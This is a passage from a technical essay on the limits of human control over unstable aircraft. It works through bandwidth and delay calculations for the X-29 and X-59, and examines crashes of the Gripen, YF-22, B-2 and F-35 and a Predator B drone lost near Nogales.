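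With *p* at 6, the pilot's error at some frequencies would reach 4.8 times the size of the intended movement, even if the pilot flew as well as the theory allows. In practice this peak would be higher, because the pilot could hold it to 4.8 only by having equally poor control at every frequency up to Ω. Improving control at any of those frequencies would raise the peak.

The peak sensitivity also determines the margin for error. Control breaks down when the combined response of pilot and aircraft reaches a critical point, where the pilot's corrections keep an oscillation going by themselves. The distance from that point is 1 divided by the peak sensitivity, which is 0.46 when *p* is 3 and 0.21 when *p* is 6. Grauer cites recommended distances of 0.5 to 0.75 for aerospace vehicles. At 0.21, the pilot would lose control with an error of about a quarter in the strength and timing of their response,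 in the worst combination and at the worst frequency.

These figures depend heavily on the bandwidth, because it is in the exponent. For *p* = 6, Stein's bandwidth range of 10 to 15 gives a lowest possible peak of 6.6 down to 3.5, and even 3.5 is far too high. For *p* = 3, it gives 2.6 down to 1.9, so a quick, well-prepared pilot might cope where another would not.

Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, *p*. A person flying by hand can meet this rule only if *p* is no more than about 1 to 1.5, which means that a deviation takes roughly half a second or longer to double.

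### The limit set by delay

A simple argument about delay leads to a similar limit. Suppose a deviation *x* grows at the rate *px*, and the operator pushes back in proportion to the deviation as it was τ seconds ago, with strength *k*:

d*x*/d*t* = *p* *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t* − τ)

If *k* is less than *p*, the push is too weak and the deviation keeps growing. If *k* is too large, the operator keeps pushing against a deviation that has already gone, overshoots, and starts a growing oscillation. There is a strength that works only if

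*p*τ < 1

For *p* = 6 the delay must be less than 0.17 seconds, and for *p* = 3 less than 0.33 seconds. If the pilot is on the ground, the radio delay also counts towards τ.

The operator has very little room for error near the limit. Any strength between *p* and about 2.5*p* will stabilise the vehicle when *p*τ is 0.5, but the strength must be between *p* and about 1.17*p* when *p*τ is 0.9.

The rule covers only the simplest kind of divergence and the simplest kind of correction. An operator who also responds to how fast the deviation is growing can tolerate a somewhat longer delay. Balancing a stick or controlling an unstable aircraft's pitch requires this kind of response, because pushing back in proportion to the tilt alone would at best leave the stick or aircraft swaying back and forth.

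### Where people lose control

Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, turned this limit into a test. A person tries to steady a simulated system that becomes more and more unstable until they lose control. The researchers found that the level of instability at which people lost control depended mainly on their effective time delay while tracking, as the delay argument predicts. This delay differs from the time it takes to react to a surprise, because the person is already watching and making corrections.

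Allen, Hogue and Parseghian, engineers at Systems Technology, where Jex worked, later compared the results with those of other laboratories. Their paper, *Control of Unstable Systems*, summarised nine studies from 1954 to 1983. It gave the limits as time constants, equal to 1/*p*, and the other columns here follow from those.

| Operator | Shortest manageable time constant | Largest *p* (rad/s) | Time to double |
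|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.5 s | 2 | 0.35 s |
| Well practised | 0.3 s | 3.3 | 0.21 s |
| Well practised, ultimate limit with a steering wheel | 0.2 s | 5 | 0.14 s |
| Well practised, ultimate limit with a stiff aircraft stick | 0.15 s | 6.7 | 0.10 s |

By these figures, the X-29's instability of 6 radians per second is just within human ability. A well-practised person with a stiff stick might control a laboratory system that unstable for a while, but they would be at their limit, with no attention to spare for navigating or finding somewhere to land. The lowest figure probably also overstates what pilots can do, because the critical tracking task is simpler than controlling an aircraft's pitch.

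Allen and colleagues warned that all of these limits are too optimistic for operators who don't expect the change. In laboratory experiments, people typically took 0.5 to 3 seconds to detect a sudden change in how a system responded, and several seconds if the system was more complicated. When *p* is 6, a deviation grows about 20-fold in half a second and 400-fold in a second. If the nose started 0.1 degrees too high, it would be about 2 degrees too high after half a second and 40 degrees too high after one second, unless the aircraft had broken up or stalled by then. When *p* is 3, the same growth takes twice as long, which still leaves very little time for a pilot who must first notice the fault.

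A pilot who notices in time may still make the wrong kind of correction. Allen and colleagues illustrated this with a car whose rear wheels lock under hard braking, which makes its direction unstable with a time constant of about 0.24 to 0.30 seconds. They calculated that a driver who kept steering in the usual way would lose control however strongly or gently they steered, and would have to change habits to keep control, for instance by looking further ahead. In track tests, drivers strayed furthest from their heading when the brakes were set up to make the rear wheels most likely to lock. A pilot who suddenly had to fly an unstable aircraft by hand would also have to abandon habits, in this case ones learned with the computer's help, and would have to keep control until landing, whereas the driver only has to keep control until the car stops.

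### The X-29 was marginal even with a computer

The X-29's computers corrected its flight far faster than a pilot could, but the aircraft was almost too unstable for them as well. Stein, who worked at Honeywell, the company that supplied the control hardware and software, took the available bandwidth as 40 radians per second. The designers also wanted good control up to about 3 radians per second, and lowering the sensitivity there raised the peak. With Ω₁ as the frequency up to which control should be good, the lowest possible peak becomes

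e^((π*p* + Ω₁)/Ω) = e^((18.8 + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7

US military specifications called for a phase margin of 45 degrees, meaning that the control loop could tolerate an extra lag of one-eighth of a cycle before becoming unstable. Stein's best design had 35 degrees. Several teams had looked for a better design with the latest mathematical tools, and he recalled that they argued for years about what one team or another was doing wrong. With a short calculation using Bode's integral, they could have seen at the start that the aircraft would be marginal. It flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification.

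Grauer's model of the X-29 at Mach 0.9 and 8,000 feet also has a phase margin of 35 degrees at a frequency of 14.3 radians per second, so an additional delay of about 0.04 seconds would have made the aircraft unstable. A person's delay is several times longer, so a pilot could not have replaced the computer in that loop.

Engineers could check the margins during flight tests. *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests on a highly augmented, statically unstable airplane* (Gera and Bosworth, 1987) describes how they calculated the control loop's response on the ground from data that the X-29 transmitted in flight. The measurements that Stein reproduced were very close to his own curve. Despite the marginal design, NASA counts 422 research missions with good handling, and Stein records that the test programme finished without incident.

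### NASA's correction and the X-59

Stein attributed the limit of 40 radians per second to the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers. Grauer checked this against NASA's detailed models and documents and concluded that neither was responsible. The fuselage did not start to bend significantly until about 70 radians per second. The computers ran 80 times a second but alternated between pitch and the other axes, so they updated each 40 times a second, which was still fast enough.

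The limit came from the actuators, which move the control surfaces, and from how the control software handled their lag. The actuators began to lag at about 20 radians per second. To offset the lag, the software used lead compensation, which acts earlier because it responds partly to how fast a measurement is changing. In one of Grauer's models, lead compensation raised the bandwidth from about 16 radians per second to about 40.

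Stein's number was therefore reasonable, but his explanation was wrong. He treated available bandwidth as fixed by the hardware, whatever the control design, while Grauer found that it depends partly on the design. This matters because the same is probably true of people. A pilot who has learned to anticipate a particular aircraft may have more bandwidth than one who hasn't, so Stein's 10 to 15 radians per second should not be taken as a biological constant. The measured human limits still support much the same conclusion about the X-29 without his estimate.

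Grauer examined six models of the X-29, covering three flight conditions with both digital and backup controls, and found the aircraft less robust than Stein had reported. The peak sensitivity was 2.7 under digital control at Mach 0.9.

The models also show that the instability varied during a flight, with the unstable pole at about 1.5 radians per second at low speed and more than 5 at Mach 0.9. A person might be able to control the aircraft at the lower figure but would be very unlikely to at the higher one. Slowing down would reduce the instability, but only if the aircraft survived long enough to do so.

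NASA's X-59, the quiet supersonic research aircraft, is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a worst-case *p* of about 3.1. It was still almost as hard to control, because its structure starts to bend at about 33 radians per second, roughly half the X-29's frequency. This ruled out the fairly simple lead compensation that had helped the X-29. The X-59's engineers also struggled to meet the standard military margins, and worked out lower ones that suited its mission.

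Grauer tried Stein's method on the X-59 with a bandwidth of 25 radians per second, estimated from the hardware. The method made the aircraft look more robust than the detailed models did, though he still judged the gain and phase margins from those models acceptable. He concluded that the method gives useful insights but is too imprecise for design.

A rough figure is enough to judge whether a pilot could take over when the answer isn't close, as with the X-29 at its most unstable. The X-59 is a closer case, because its worst-case time to double is about 0.22 seconds, near the limit for well-practised operators. A test pilot who was expecting the failure might keep control of the aircraft for a time, but a deviation would grow more than 20-fold during each second that an unprepared pilot spent working out what had happened.

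### Protecting the computer

Stein wrote that if the controller of an aircraft like the X-29 fails, "you eject or you die." But Christian Gelzer, chief historian at the NASA centre that tested the X-29, told CNN that engineers had concluded that if all three flight computers failed together, the aircraft would break up around the pilot before the pilot could eject.

The flight computer is therefore the safeguard, and designers have to make sure that at least one computer keeps working. The X-29 had three digital computers and three analogue backups. If one digital computer failed, the other two kept the aircraft under control. If two failed, the system switched to the analogue computers, and it could still work if one of those failed too. NASA considered the risk of the whole system failing equivalent to the risk of a mechanical failure in a conventional control system.

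Extra computers greatly improve reliability as long as they fail independently. Suppose each computer fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that at least two out of three fail in the same hour is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or three in 100 million. With five computers, the chance that at least three fail in the same hour is about 10 × (1/10,000)³, or one in 100 billion. But a design flaw that disabled every computer once in ten million hours would be more likely than either of these failures.

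Comparing the copies is also difficult because each has its own sensors and clock, so their outputs differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. The designers have to decide how large a difference counts as a failure. If the control software accumulates small errors, the outputs of healthy copies drift apart until the difference exceeds any limit. A common solution is to have the copies exchange data so that they all work from the same numbers and their outputs should match exactly. The links between them then have to be very reliable too, and the copies still share any design errors.

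The Space Shuttle backed up its four identical primary channels with a fifth, different one to guard against shared errors. The Airbus A320 instead had four channels using two brands of processor, with different software written by separate teams. Using different channels makes a shared error less likely, but their outputs also differ more when they are working correctly, so it is harder to decide when one has failed.

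A simple backup can still be robust. In Grauer's models of the X-29 at Mach 0.9, the phase margin was about 35 degrees with either the digital computers or the much simpler analogue backup, and the peak sensitivity was lower with the backup, at 2.0. However, the aircraft would have been lost if the control response fell by about 39% with the backup, compared with about 54% with the digital system.

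Unlike the X-29, the A320 is a stable aircraft. If all its electronic controls fail in cruise, it keeps flying, and the pilots can bring it down with a limited mechanical trim system. But Stein thought losing all control just before an automatic touchdown could be catastrophic. Designers at Boeing told him they were unlikely to build an unstable airliner unless it was supersonic.

Redundant computers offer no protection if the operators can turn them off at the wrong moment. Stein's example was the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, which was unstable at low power and diverged about as fast as a ten-foot stick falls over. The operators disabled automatic shutdown circuits at least twice on the night of the accident. Stein believed those circuits would otherwise have had time to save the plant. For the same reason, the pilot of an unstable aircraft shouldn't be able to disconnect the stabilising computer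 as easily as an ordinary autopilot.

Even with the computers working, the pilot can endanger the aircraft by giving large commands that demand more movement than the control surfaces can deliver. This happened in two crashes of Sweden's Gripen fighter. The pilot has the best chance to help before the last working computer fails. After a single failure, the remaining computers keep the aircraft steady, and the pilot has time to slow down and land.

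## Accidents in which a trained pilot could not save the aircraft

Six crashes of military aircraft between 1989 and 2025 show two ways a capable pilot can lose an aircraft whose engines still work. In two crashes of Sweden's Gripen fighter and one of the American YF-22, the pilot's corrections took effect too late and increased the motion the pilot was trying to stop. In the crashes of a B-2 bomber and two F-35 fighters, the flight computers acted on false data. Everyone on board survived all six crashes.

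A few accidents chosen for what they explain can show why a pilot could not save the aircraft, but not how often this happens. Defense News' *Software glitch during turbulence caused Air Force F-35 crash in Utah* (2023) reports that the 2022 crash at Hill Air Force Base was only the second accident to destroy a US Air Force F-35A since the jets began flying in 2012.

### When a control surface reaches its top speed

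The actuators that move a control surface have a maximum speed. Suppose it is *R* = 60 degrees per second, and the pilot and computer together command the surface to swing back and forth at a frequency ω of 6 radians per second, or about once a second. If the command swings *A* degrees each way, its highest speed is *A*ω, so the surface can keep up only if

*A*ω ≤ *R*

In this example, the surface can follow a command that swings up to 10 degrees each way. If the command swings further, the surface falls behind and keeps moving in one direction at top speed until it meets the command, which has already turned back, before reversing. Once the command's highest speed is about twice the surface's top speed, the surface moves at top speed all the time. It then swings π*R*/(2ω) each way and lags the command by an angle of arccos(π*R*/(2*A*ω)).

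| Commanded swing each way | Actual swing each way | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 10° | none |
| 20° | 15.7° | 0.11 s |
| 30° | 15.7° | 0.17 s |

Raising the command from 20 to 30 degrees delays the surface's response without moving it any further. Stein describes the surface's speed limit as a loss of available bandwidth that affects only large movements. The aircraft can therefore handle well in gentle flight and show no sign of the problem.

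A pilot-induced oscillation is a growing oscillation that the pilot's own corrections sustain. If the nose rises further than the pilot wanted, the pilot pushes the stick forward. But the control surfaces are already moving at top speed in the other direction, so they take longer than usual to reverse. The nose is still rising, so the pilot pushes harder. When the surfaces finally take effect, the nose drops too far, and the pilot pulls back, again late and harder than before. Each correction would be reasonable if the aircraft responded at its usual speed.

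### How large a disturbance is too large

The delay is especially dangerous in an open-loop unstable aircraft, where a deviation *x* grows at a rate *px*. Suppose the surfaces start in a neutral position, and their corrective effect can increase no faster than a rate *r*. If they move at full speed in the right direction from the first instant, the deviation after a time *t* is

*x*(*t*) = (*x*₀ − *r*/*p*²)e^(*pt*) + (*r*/*p*²)(1 + *pt*)

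where *x*₀ is the deviation at the start. The exponential part eventually outgrows the rest, so the surfaces can catch the deviation only if

*x*₀ < *r*/*p*²

An aircraft that diverges twice as fast can recover from a disturbance only a quarter as large. The control surfaces' limited range of movement may further reduce the size of disturbance it can recover from.

The pilot's previous correction can also reduce the limit. If the control surfaces start with an effect *w* in the wrong direction, they first have to undo it, and the limit drops to *r*/*p*² − *w*/*p*. This usually happens during a pilot-induced oscillation, because the surfaces are still responding to the last command when the aircraft needs the opposite one. A pilot who makes large, rapid corrections therefore narrows the range of disturbances from which the aircraft can recover.

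### The Gripen and the YF-22

The first Gripen crashed on 2 February 1989 while landing from one of its early test flights, and the pilot had minor injuries. When Stein discussed the crash in a lecture that December, he did not yet have the official findings. He relied on media reports that the control hardware had worked but the control laws had become unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. He estimated that the Gripen diverged about half as fast as the X-29, which implies that a deviation doubled in about 0.23 seconds.

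Saab, the manufacturer, had already redesigned the control laws by the time of the lecture. Stein expected limited improvement. Engineers can lower the bandwidth so that the control surfaces reach their speed limit less often, but Bode's integral implies that the aircraft will then counteract disturbances less well.

On 8 August 1993, the same test pilot lost another Gripen during an air display over Stockholm. As he came out of a turn at low height, he moved the stick far and fast, and the control surfaces could not keep up. He ejected within seconds. The Swedish investigators found that Saab and its customer had known that large, rapid stick movements could start a growing oscillation, but had considered it so unlikely that they didn't tell the pilots.

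The YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, crashed at Edwards Air Force Base in California on 25 April 1992. During a low pass for publicity, about 40 feet above the runway, its nose began to pitch up and down, and it hit the runway. According to *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), the record of a meeting held by AGARD, NATO's aerospace research body, the pilot knew he had a control problem but not that he was in a pilot-induced oscillation. The workshop's participants considered this typical. Pilots in such an oscillation feel disconnected from what the aircraft is doing, so they have little reason to suspect that their own corrections are causing the motion.

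A pilot can in principle end the oscillation by letting go of the stick or holding it still. The computers may then steady the aircraft, if the deviation is still within the range they can correct. But the pilot must first recognise the oscillation and then act against training and instinct. At 40 feet, there is also very little time for the motion to die down before the aircraft hits the ground. It is therefore doubtful that the pilot in any of the three crashes could realistically have saved the aircraft once the oscillation had grown large.

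The 1993 crash looks more avoidable than the other two. A gentler display could have prevented the emergency, but the pilot didn't know that large, rapid stick movements were dangerous.

AGARD also notes that every catastrophic pilot-induced oscillation shown at the workshop involved control surfaces moving at their speed limit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any oscillation violent enough to destroy an aircraft probably requires very fast surface movements, whatever started it. The delay added at that limit still explains how an oscillation that a pilot could have controlled becomes uncontrollable.

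### Finding the oscillation before the first flight

Pilots have experienced these oscillations since the Wright brothers' first aircraft, and engineers often blamed the pilots. The programme for the XF-89, an early jet, dealt with the problem by changing the pilot. Pilots were reluctant to report the oscillations because they expected to be blamed. Ralph A'Harrah, a speaker at the workshop, preferred the name "aircraft-pilot coupling" because he regarded the problem as a failure in the design of the control system, to which the pilot contributes simply by doing the job. His view is persuasive, since the pilot can't know that the surfaces have stopped keeping up with the controls.

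Engineers sometimes found the problem before the first flight. AGARD records that they had identified a possible oscillation in both the Gripen and the YF-16 before flight trials began, but nobody acted on the warning in time. On Israel's Lavi fighter, tests in a moving simulator showed that a pilot's corrections during a crosswind landing could fall out of step with the aircraft's motion when the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could. The engineers corrected this before the first flight. The Lavi never had a pilot-induced oscillation, but only a few prototypes had flown when Israel cancelled the programme in 1987.

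Simulator tests find the problem only if pilots fly tasks that require larger and quicker corrections than ordinary flight, such as landing precisely in turbulence, refuelling in the air or tracking another aircraft. The workshop's participants wanted designers to test control systems with such tasks, but they did not agree on which mathematical criteria a safe design should meet.

Designers can also limit the commands that reach the control surfaces. The simplest way is to reduce or slow large stick inputs, which makes the aircraft somewhat less agile. After the second Gripen crash, Saab adopted a filter that makes a surface reverse as soon as the command reverses, instead of continuing until it meets the command. In the example with the 30-degree command, this would remove most of the 0.17-second delay, although the surface still couldn't swing further than 15.7 degrees. The Gripen has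 since flown for three decades without another well-known crash of this kind. That record is encouraging, but it can't be attributed to the filter alone, because Saab also made other changes and pilots now know about the danger.

### Water in the B-2's sensors

A flight computer can also make an aircraft impossible to recover without any oscillation. On 23 February 2008, a B-2 bomber crashed 17 seconds after taking off from Andersen Air Force Base in Guam. Both pilots ejected, and one was injured. In *The Unknown Known*, a briefing for NASA managers, the agency's safety chiefs reconstructed the sequence from the Air Force's findings (O'Connor and Lloyd, 2009).

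The B-2 had 24 sensors measuring the air pressure around it, and its four flight computers used the readings to calculate speed and angle of attack. An hour before take-off, the crew saw a message that the air data system needed calibrating. Three of the sensors were damp. The maintenance crew followed the published procedure, which cleared the message by adjusting the system to the damp sensors' readings. At take-off the pilots turned on the sensor heating, as their checklist required. The sensors dried out, and the adjustment then made their readings wrong.

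The pilots' only warning was a yellow air data caution that lit for several seconds during the take-off run. When it came on, their display showed more than 100 knots, the speed at which a B-2 crew decides whether to stop or continue. The light went out and they continued. The aircraft was 12 knots slower than the display showed, so if the display read below 112 knots when the light came on, they had not yet reached the decision speed.

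Just after lift-off, the B-2's computers calculated a negative angle of attack and pitched the nose up by about 30 degrees. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B-2 Felled By Sensor Problem* reported that, according to Floyd Carpenter, the general who led the investigation, the bomber rose about 80 feet before it stalled and rolled left. The pilots ejected when the left wingtip touched the ground. Carpenter said that neither the pilots nor the technicians had made an error, according to KUAM's *B-2 bomber crash caused by moisture, data error* (2009). O'Connor and Lloyd write that the crew could not recover after the pitch-up. A heavy aircraft that is slow, close to the ground and pointing steeply upwards has neither the speed to keep climbing nor the height to lower its nose and accelerate.

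No pilot could have recovered the B-2 after the pitch-up, but better-informed people might have stopped it from taking off. In 2006, engineers had suggested heating the sensors to dry them before calibration. Some technicians and pilots knew this technique, but nobody had added it to the written procedures. Carpenter said the technique would probably have prevented the crash, according to the Honolulu Advertiser. The altimeter was also wrong by 136 feet before take-off, but no sign beside the runway gave the airfield's elevation, so the crew had nothing to compare the reading with.

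Most of the people involved regarded the calibration as a harmless adjustment to the altimeter and did not know that the computers used the same data to fly the aircraft. O'Connor and Lloyd quote the investigators as saying that they had to consult design engineers who had left the B-2 programme more than ten years earlier. The organisation maintaining the aircraft no longer understood the danger, so a pilot could hardly be expected to suspect it.

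### Nine seconds at Hill

On 19 October 2022, an F-35A returning to Hill Air Force Base in Utah, the third of four to land, flew into the wake of the aircraft ahead. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) records the sequence of events to the second.

| Time since entering the wake | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot felt a slight rumbling |
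| 2 s | A light and a sound warned of degraded air data |
| 3 s | The aircraft left the wake, and the pilot selected full afterburner to abandon the landing |
| 6 s | The left wing dropped sharply |
| 7 s | The aircraft departed from controlled flight |
| 8 s | The pilot again applied full stick against the roll |
| 9 s | The pilot ejected, about 200 feet above the ground |

The pilot began to respond about a second after the caution. The FAA accepts the same delay for autopilot faults on approach in its flight-test guide for airliners, so a slow reaction doesn't explain the loss.

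The F-35 has an air data probe on each side of the nose. The wake disturbed the airflow so much that the software rejected the left probe's readings. It then alternately rejected and accepted the right probe's readings several times within three seconds, each time switching between its main source of air data and a backup.

To avoid jerking the control surfaces at each switch, the software added a correction that faded over about four seconds. This worked for a single switch, but when several came in quick succession, the software added each new correction to what remained of the earlier ones. If the corrections were equal, faded steadily and came one second apart, the total just after the third would be 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.25 times the size of one correction. On the real aircraft, the error in the calculated angle of attack grew to more than 40 degrees.

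The computers were then moving the control surfaces correctly for a flight condition that didn't exist. An F-35 test pilot watching from the ground saw the surfaces making large, rapid movements and the aircraft flying sideways by 30 to 40 degrees, though the software normally limits sideslip on approach to 8 degrees. He told the investigators there was "virtually no chance of recovering from that".

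The investigators tried to reproduce the fault in the simulator at Hill, which is not an exact replica of the aircraft. Every attempt ended in loss of control without apparent warning, and the harder the pilots tried to counter the motion, the more violently the simulated aircraft went out of control. A gentler response might therefore have delayed the loss of control, but it would not have corrected the false data, and the aircraft was low and slow. The U.S. Air Force board concluded that the pilot had no opportunity to recover.

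But he could have avoided the wake. In the light wind, pilots had to land at least 9,000 feet apart, and he was only 3,000 to 4,000 feet behind the aircraft in front. One of the other pilots had heard the instruction on the airfield's recorded weather report but didn't pass it on. The board considered that everyone should have known to increase the spacing from the wind report alone, and listed the accident pilot's failure to do so as a substantial contributing factor.

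That judgement is reasonable, but the spacing rule existed to prevent a wake from rolling an aircraft close to the ground. In more than 600,000 flight hours, nobody had discovered that a wake could corrupt the F-35's air data so badly. Most of the F-35 pilots interviewed said that they regularly flew through wakes. A pilot who accepted a little extra turbulence would therefore not have known about this risk. The board also criticised the general F-35 manual, which told pilots to increase spacing when they expected wake turbulence but gave no distance. The equivalent F-16 manual required at least 6,000 feet.

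### Fifty minutes at Eielson

On 28 January 2025, the nose wheel of an F-35A from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska did not retract properly after take-off. When the pilot lowered it again, it locked at an angle to the left. The aircraft was otherwise flying normally, so the pilot worked through the checklists and then spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with five engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer. They included specialists in software, flight safety and landing gear.

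The group treated the problem as a crooked wheel. The pilot twice touched down and took off again, hoping that contact with the runway would straighten it. According to the Air Force's accident report, published in August 2025, about a third of the fluid in the nose gear and the right main gear was water, which had frozen. An aircraft's landing gear legs compress under its weight on the ground and should extend in the air. After the second attempt, ice kept the main legs from extending fully, so their sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground.

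The flight computers then switched to the control laws for moving along a runway, and the aircraft became uncontrollable in the air. The software was no longer translating stick movements into the commands an airborne aircraft needs, so no flying technique could be expected to work. The pilot ejected with minor injuries.

Nine months earlier, a Lockheed Martin maintenance newsletter had warned that these sensors could malfunction in extreme cold and make the aircraft hard to control. The investigators thought that if the engineers on the call had consulted it, they would probably have advised the pilot to land and stop, or to make a controlled ejection, instead of attempting a second touch-and-go. A controlled ejection would still have lost the aircraft, but the pilot could have chosen where and when.

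The extra time and expertise did not help because everyone was working from the same incomplete diagnosis. It would have helped to ask what the software would do if the sensors gave a false reading after the next touchdown. They had 50 minutes to look for the answer, so the Eielson crash was much more avoidable than the one at Hill. Another F-35 at the base had a similar icing problem nine days later but landed safely.

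### Checking the data before acting on it

On the 737 MAX, pilots could in principle cut power to the trim motor and fly by hand. The pilots of the B-2 and the F-35s had no equivalent switch, because every control input went through the computers that were using the false data. Designers therefore have to prevent the computers from acting on false data.

Comparing sensors with one another is the usual safeguard, but it had a different weakness in each case. On the B-2, calibration had removed the disagreement that the computers might have detected. O'Connor and Lloyd recommend checking such a system against an outside reference, such as the airfield's known elevation. At Hill, the same wake disturbed the probes on both sides, so comparing left with right could not reveal the true values. Comparing the probes with the gyroscopes and accelerometers, which don't depend on the airflow, would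 be more promising. The software could also cap the total correction, or discard the old correction before adding a new one.

At Eielson, checking the landing gear sensors against airspeed and height might have kept the aircraft in flight mode. But requiring too much evidence of a landing can cause a different accident. In 1993, a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, partly because its computers delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until the wheels registered the touchdown. Designers have to weigh the danger of entering ground mode in the air against that of entering it late on a short runway.

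The evidence for these remedies is weaker than the evidence for what went wrong. Drying the B-2's sensors before calibration had already worked at Guam, so there was good evidence for making it a written requirement. Engineers can test a fix for the Hill fault directly by running the same sequence of probe failures in the simulator with new software and checking whether the aircraft stays under control. However, such tests cover only the sequences that somebody thinks to try, and apparently nobody had tried that one before October 2022.

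## Operators on the ground and operators in charge of several aircraft

The F-35 pilot at Hill felt a rumble two seconds before a light and a sound warned him about the air data. A remote pilot would have had only the warning. People on board can hear an engine stop, feel the aircraft slow down or drop, and see the horizon tilt. A remote pilot has to work this out from whatever numbers and camera pictures the designers thought to send. The remote pilot's commands also take time to reach the aircraft, and sometimes never reach it.

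Being on the ground also has advantages. Pilots can take turns on an all-night flight, so nobody has to watch a quiet screen for many hours. They can phone a colleague or move to another control station. The crew of a Predator B drone did all of these things one night in April 2006 and still lost the aircraft.

### How much delay a remote pilot can tolerate

A remote pilot sees a deviation only after the data have come down from the aircraft, and the correction then has to travel back up. This round trip adds to the delay τ in the limit *p*τ < 1 for simple hand correction. Under that limit, the deviation must take longer than 0.69τ to double. If the round trip takes 1 second and the pilot 0.2 seconds, the doubling time must be more than about 0.8 seconds.

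Delays vary widely between real links. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026) reports round trips of about 0.03 seconds over a private 5G network and 0.15 to 0.20 seconds over a satellite link, measured with the equipment stationary on the ground. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) tested a Starlink connection on a drone and reports round trips often below 0.05 seconds. Unmanned Systems Technology (2026), a trade publication, reported delays of 0.6 to 1.6 seconds in tests of drone telemetry over the Iridium satellite network. The review *UAV Command and Control, Navigation and Surveillance* (2018) gives a general figure of 0.5 seconds for geostationary satellites, which orbit much higher.

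| Link | Round trip | Time to double must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Private 5G network | 0.03 s | 0.16 s |
| Starlink, when fast | 0.05 s | 0.17 s |
| Satellite link in the ground test | 0.15–0.20 s | 0.24–0.28 s |
| Geostationary satellite | 0.5 s | 0.48 s |
| Iridium | 0.6–1.6 s | 0.55–1.2 s |

The last column again allows 0.2 seconds for the person. Its figures are optimistic because control is barely possible at the limit and the network times exclude the time a camera and display need to process a picture. The type of orbit is also a poor guide to the delay. The 2018 review gives 10 to 30 milliseconds for satellites in low orbit, but Iridium's satellites are also in low orbit, and the slowest typical round trip in the tests was more than 50 times as long. Designers have to measure the delay on the actual link and plan for the times when it is longer.

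A remote pilot using any of these links could correct a spiral that takes 15 seconds to double. But on most of them, a remote pilot could not stabilise the X-59, whose deviations at worst double in about 0.22 seconds. Stabilisation therefore has to stay on board, and the remote pilot tells the aircraft where to go instead of moving its control surfaces. Over the Predator B's Iridium backup link, for example, the pilot could control the aircraft only through the autopilot functions that held its altitude, airspeed and heading.

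Spacecraft operators have even less choice. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and at least six minutes to Mars and back, so a lander has to steer itself down.

### When the link is lost

Lost link means the radio connection between the remote pilot and the aircraft has failed. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* found that the satellite link took a few minutes to reconnect. An aircraft flying at 220 knots covers 11 nautical miles in three minutes, so it needs a plan for what to do until the link returns.

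According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), a Predator B that lost its link would turn to a preset heading, go to full power and climb for 51 seconds. It would skip the climb if it was already near or above a preset altitude. It would then fly to a point 2.5 nautical miles away at that altitude, and from there follow a preset route until somebody restored the link. It could not land by itself, so if nobody restored the link, it would eventually run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route.

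A fixed plan lets air traffic controllers predict where the aircraft will go, but the plan has to suit the place where the link fails. On the night of the accident, the aircraft was patrolling the Mexican border at 15,000 feet, in a block of airspace that started at 14,000, but the pilot who prepared the mission had set the lost-link altitude to 9,000 feet. Even an aircraft in working order would have descended out of its protected airspace after losing its link. It would also have been harder to reach at the lower altitude, because its main radio link needed a clear line of sight from the ground station. Controllers expected it to stay at 15,000 feet, as it had several times before when the link failed.

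The route also had problems. A contractor chose the points using a website of satellite images, some of them one to three years old, and US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which owned the aircraft, checked the points on the same website. Neither used any other method to check that the points avoided populated areas. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) found no standard, safety-based method for designing such routes. Pilots did not know where the aircraft would first go if the link failed, and CBP had changed the routes without telling air traffic control. The NTSB wanted future procedures to send an aircraft to a safe place to crash if it can't regain its link.

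### The Predator B crash near Nogales

The ground station in Arizona had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Either console could fly the aircraft, so the pilot could switch if one failed. Both had a "condition lever" whose function depended on who was using the console. For the pilot, the forward position kept fuel flowing to the engine and the middle position cut it off. For the camera operator, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually stayed in the middle.

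The pilot took over for his second shift at 03:00 on 25 April 2006, and his console froze soon afterwards. Sixteen lockups had been logged since December, including two just before this flight took off. The technician had responded the previous afternoon by swapping the main processor cards between the two consoles, which seemed to help.

The pilot decided to move to the camera console. Under the checklist, he should have matched that console's levers to those on his own before transferring control, with a pilot in each seat, but he was in a hurry and did not use it. The agent had left the room, and the instructor who should have been there was in a hangar across the ramp, so the pilot called him on a mobile phone. Control passed to the camera console at 03:32:57 with its lever in the middle position, which stopped the engine.

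An engine-out warning appeared four seconds later on a lower screen, among many other highlighted warnings that the system did not rank. The upper display would have shown the engine readings in red, but at the camera console it was not set up to show flight data. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought they had lost the satellite link. The pilot would probably have noticed the engine's silence if he had been on board. From the ground, he saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and he concluded that the second console had frozen too.

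Only one console had frozen, and the NTSB found that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. Instead, he and the technician cut the radio link so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure and climb to safety. This would have been sensible if both consoles had frozen. But the engine was off, so the aircraft glided downwards along the lost-link route until hills or the horizon blocked the radio signal. The aircraft had also switched off its backup satellite link to save its battery, and the automatic ignition did not work without that link.

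Shortly after the technician cut the link, the instructor reached the ground station and noticed that the levers were in the wrong positions. By then the crew could not reconnect. The aircraft crashed at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

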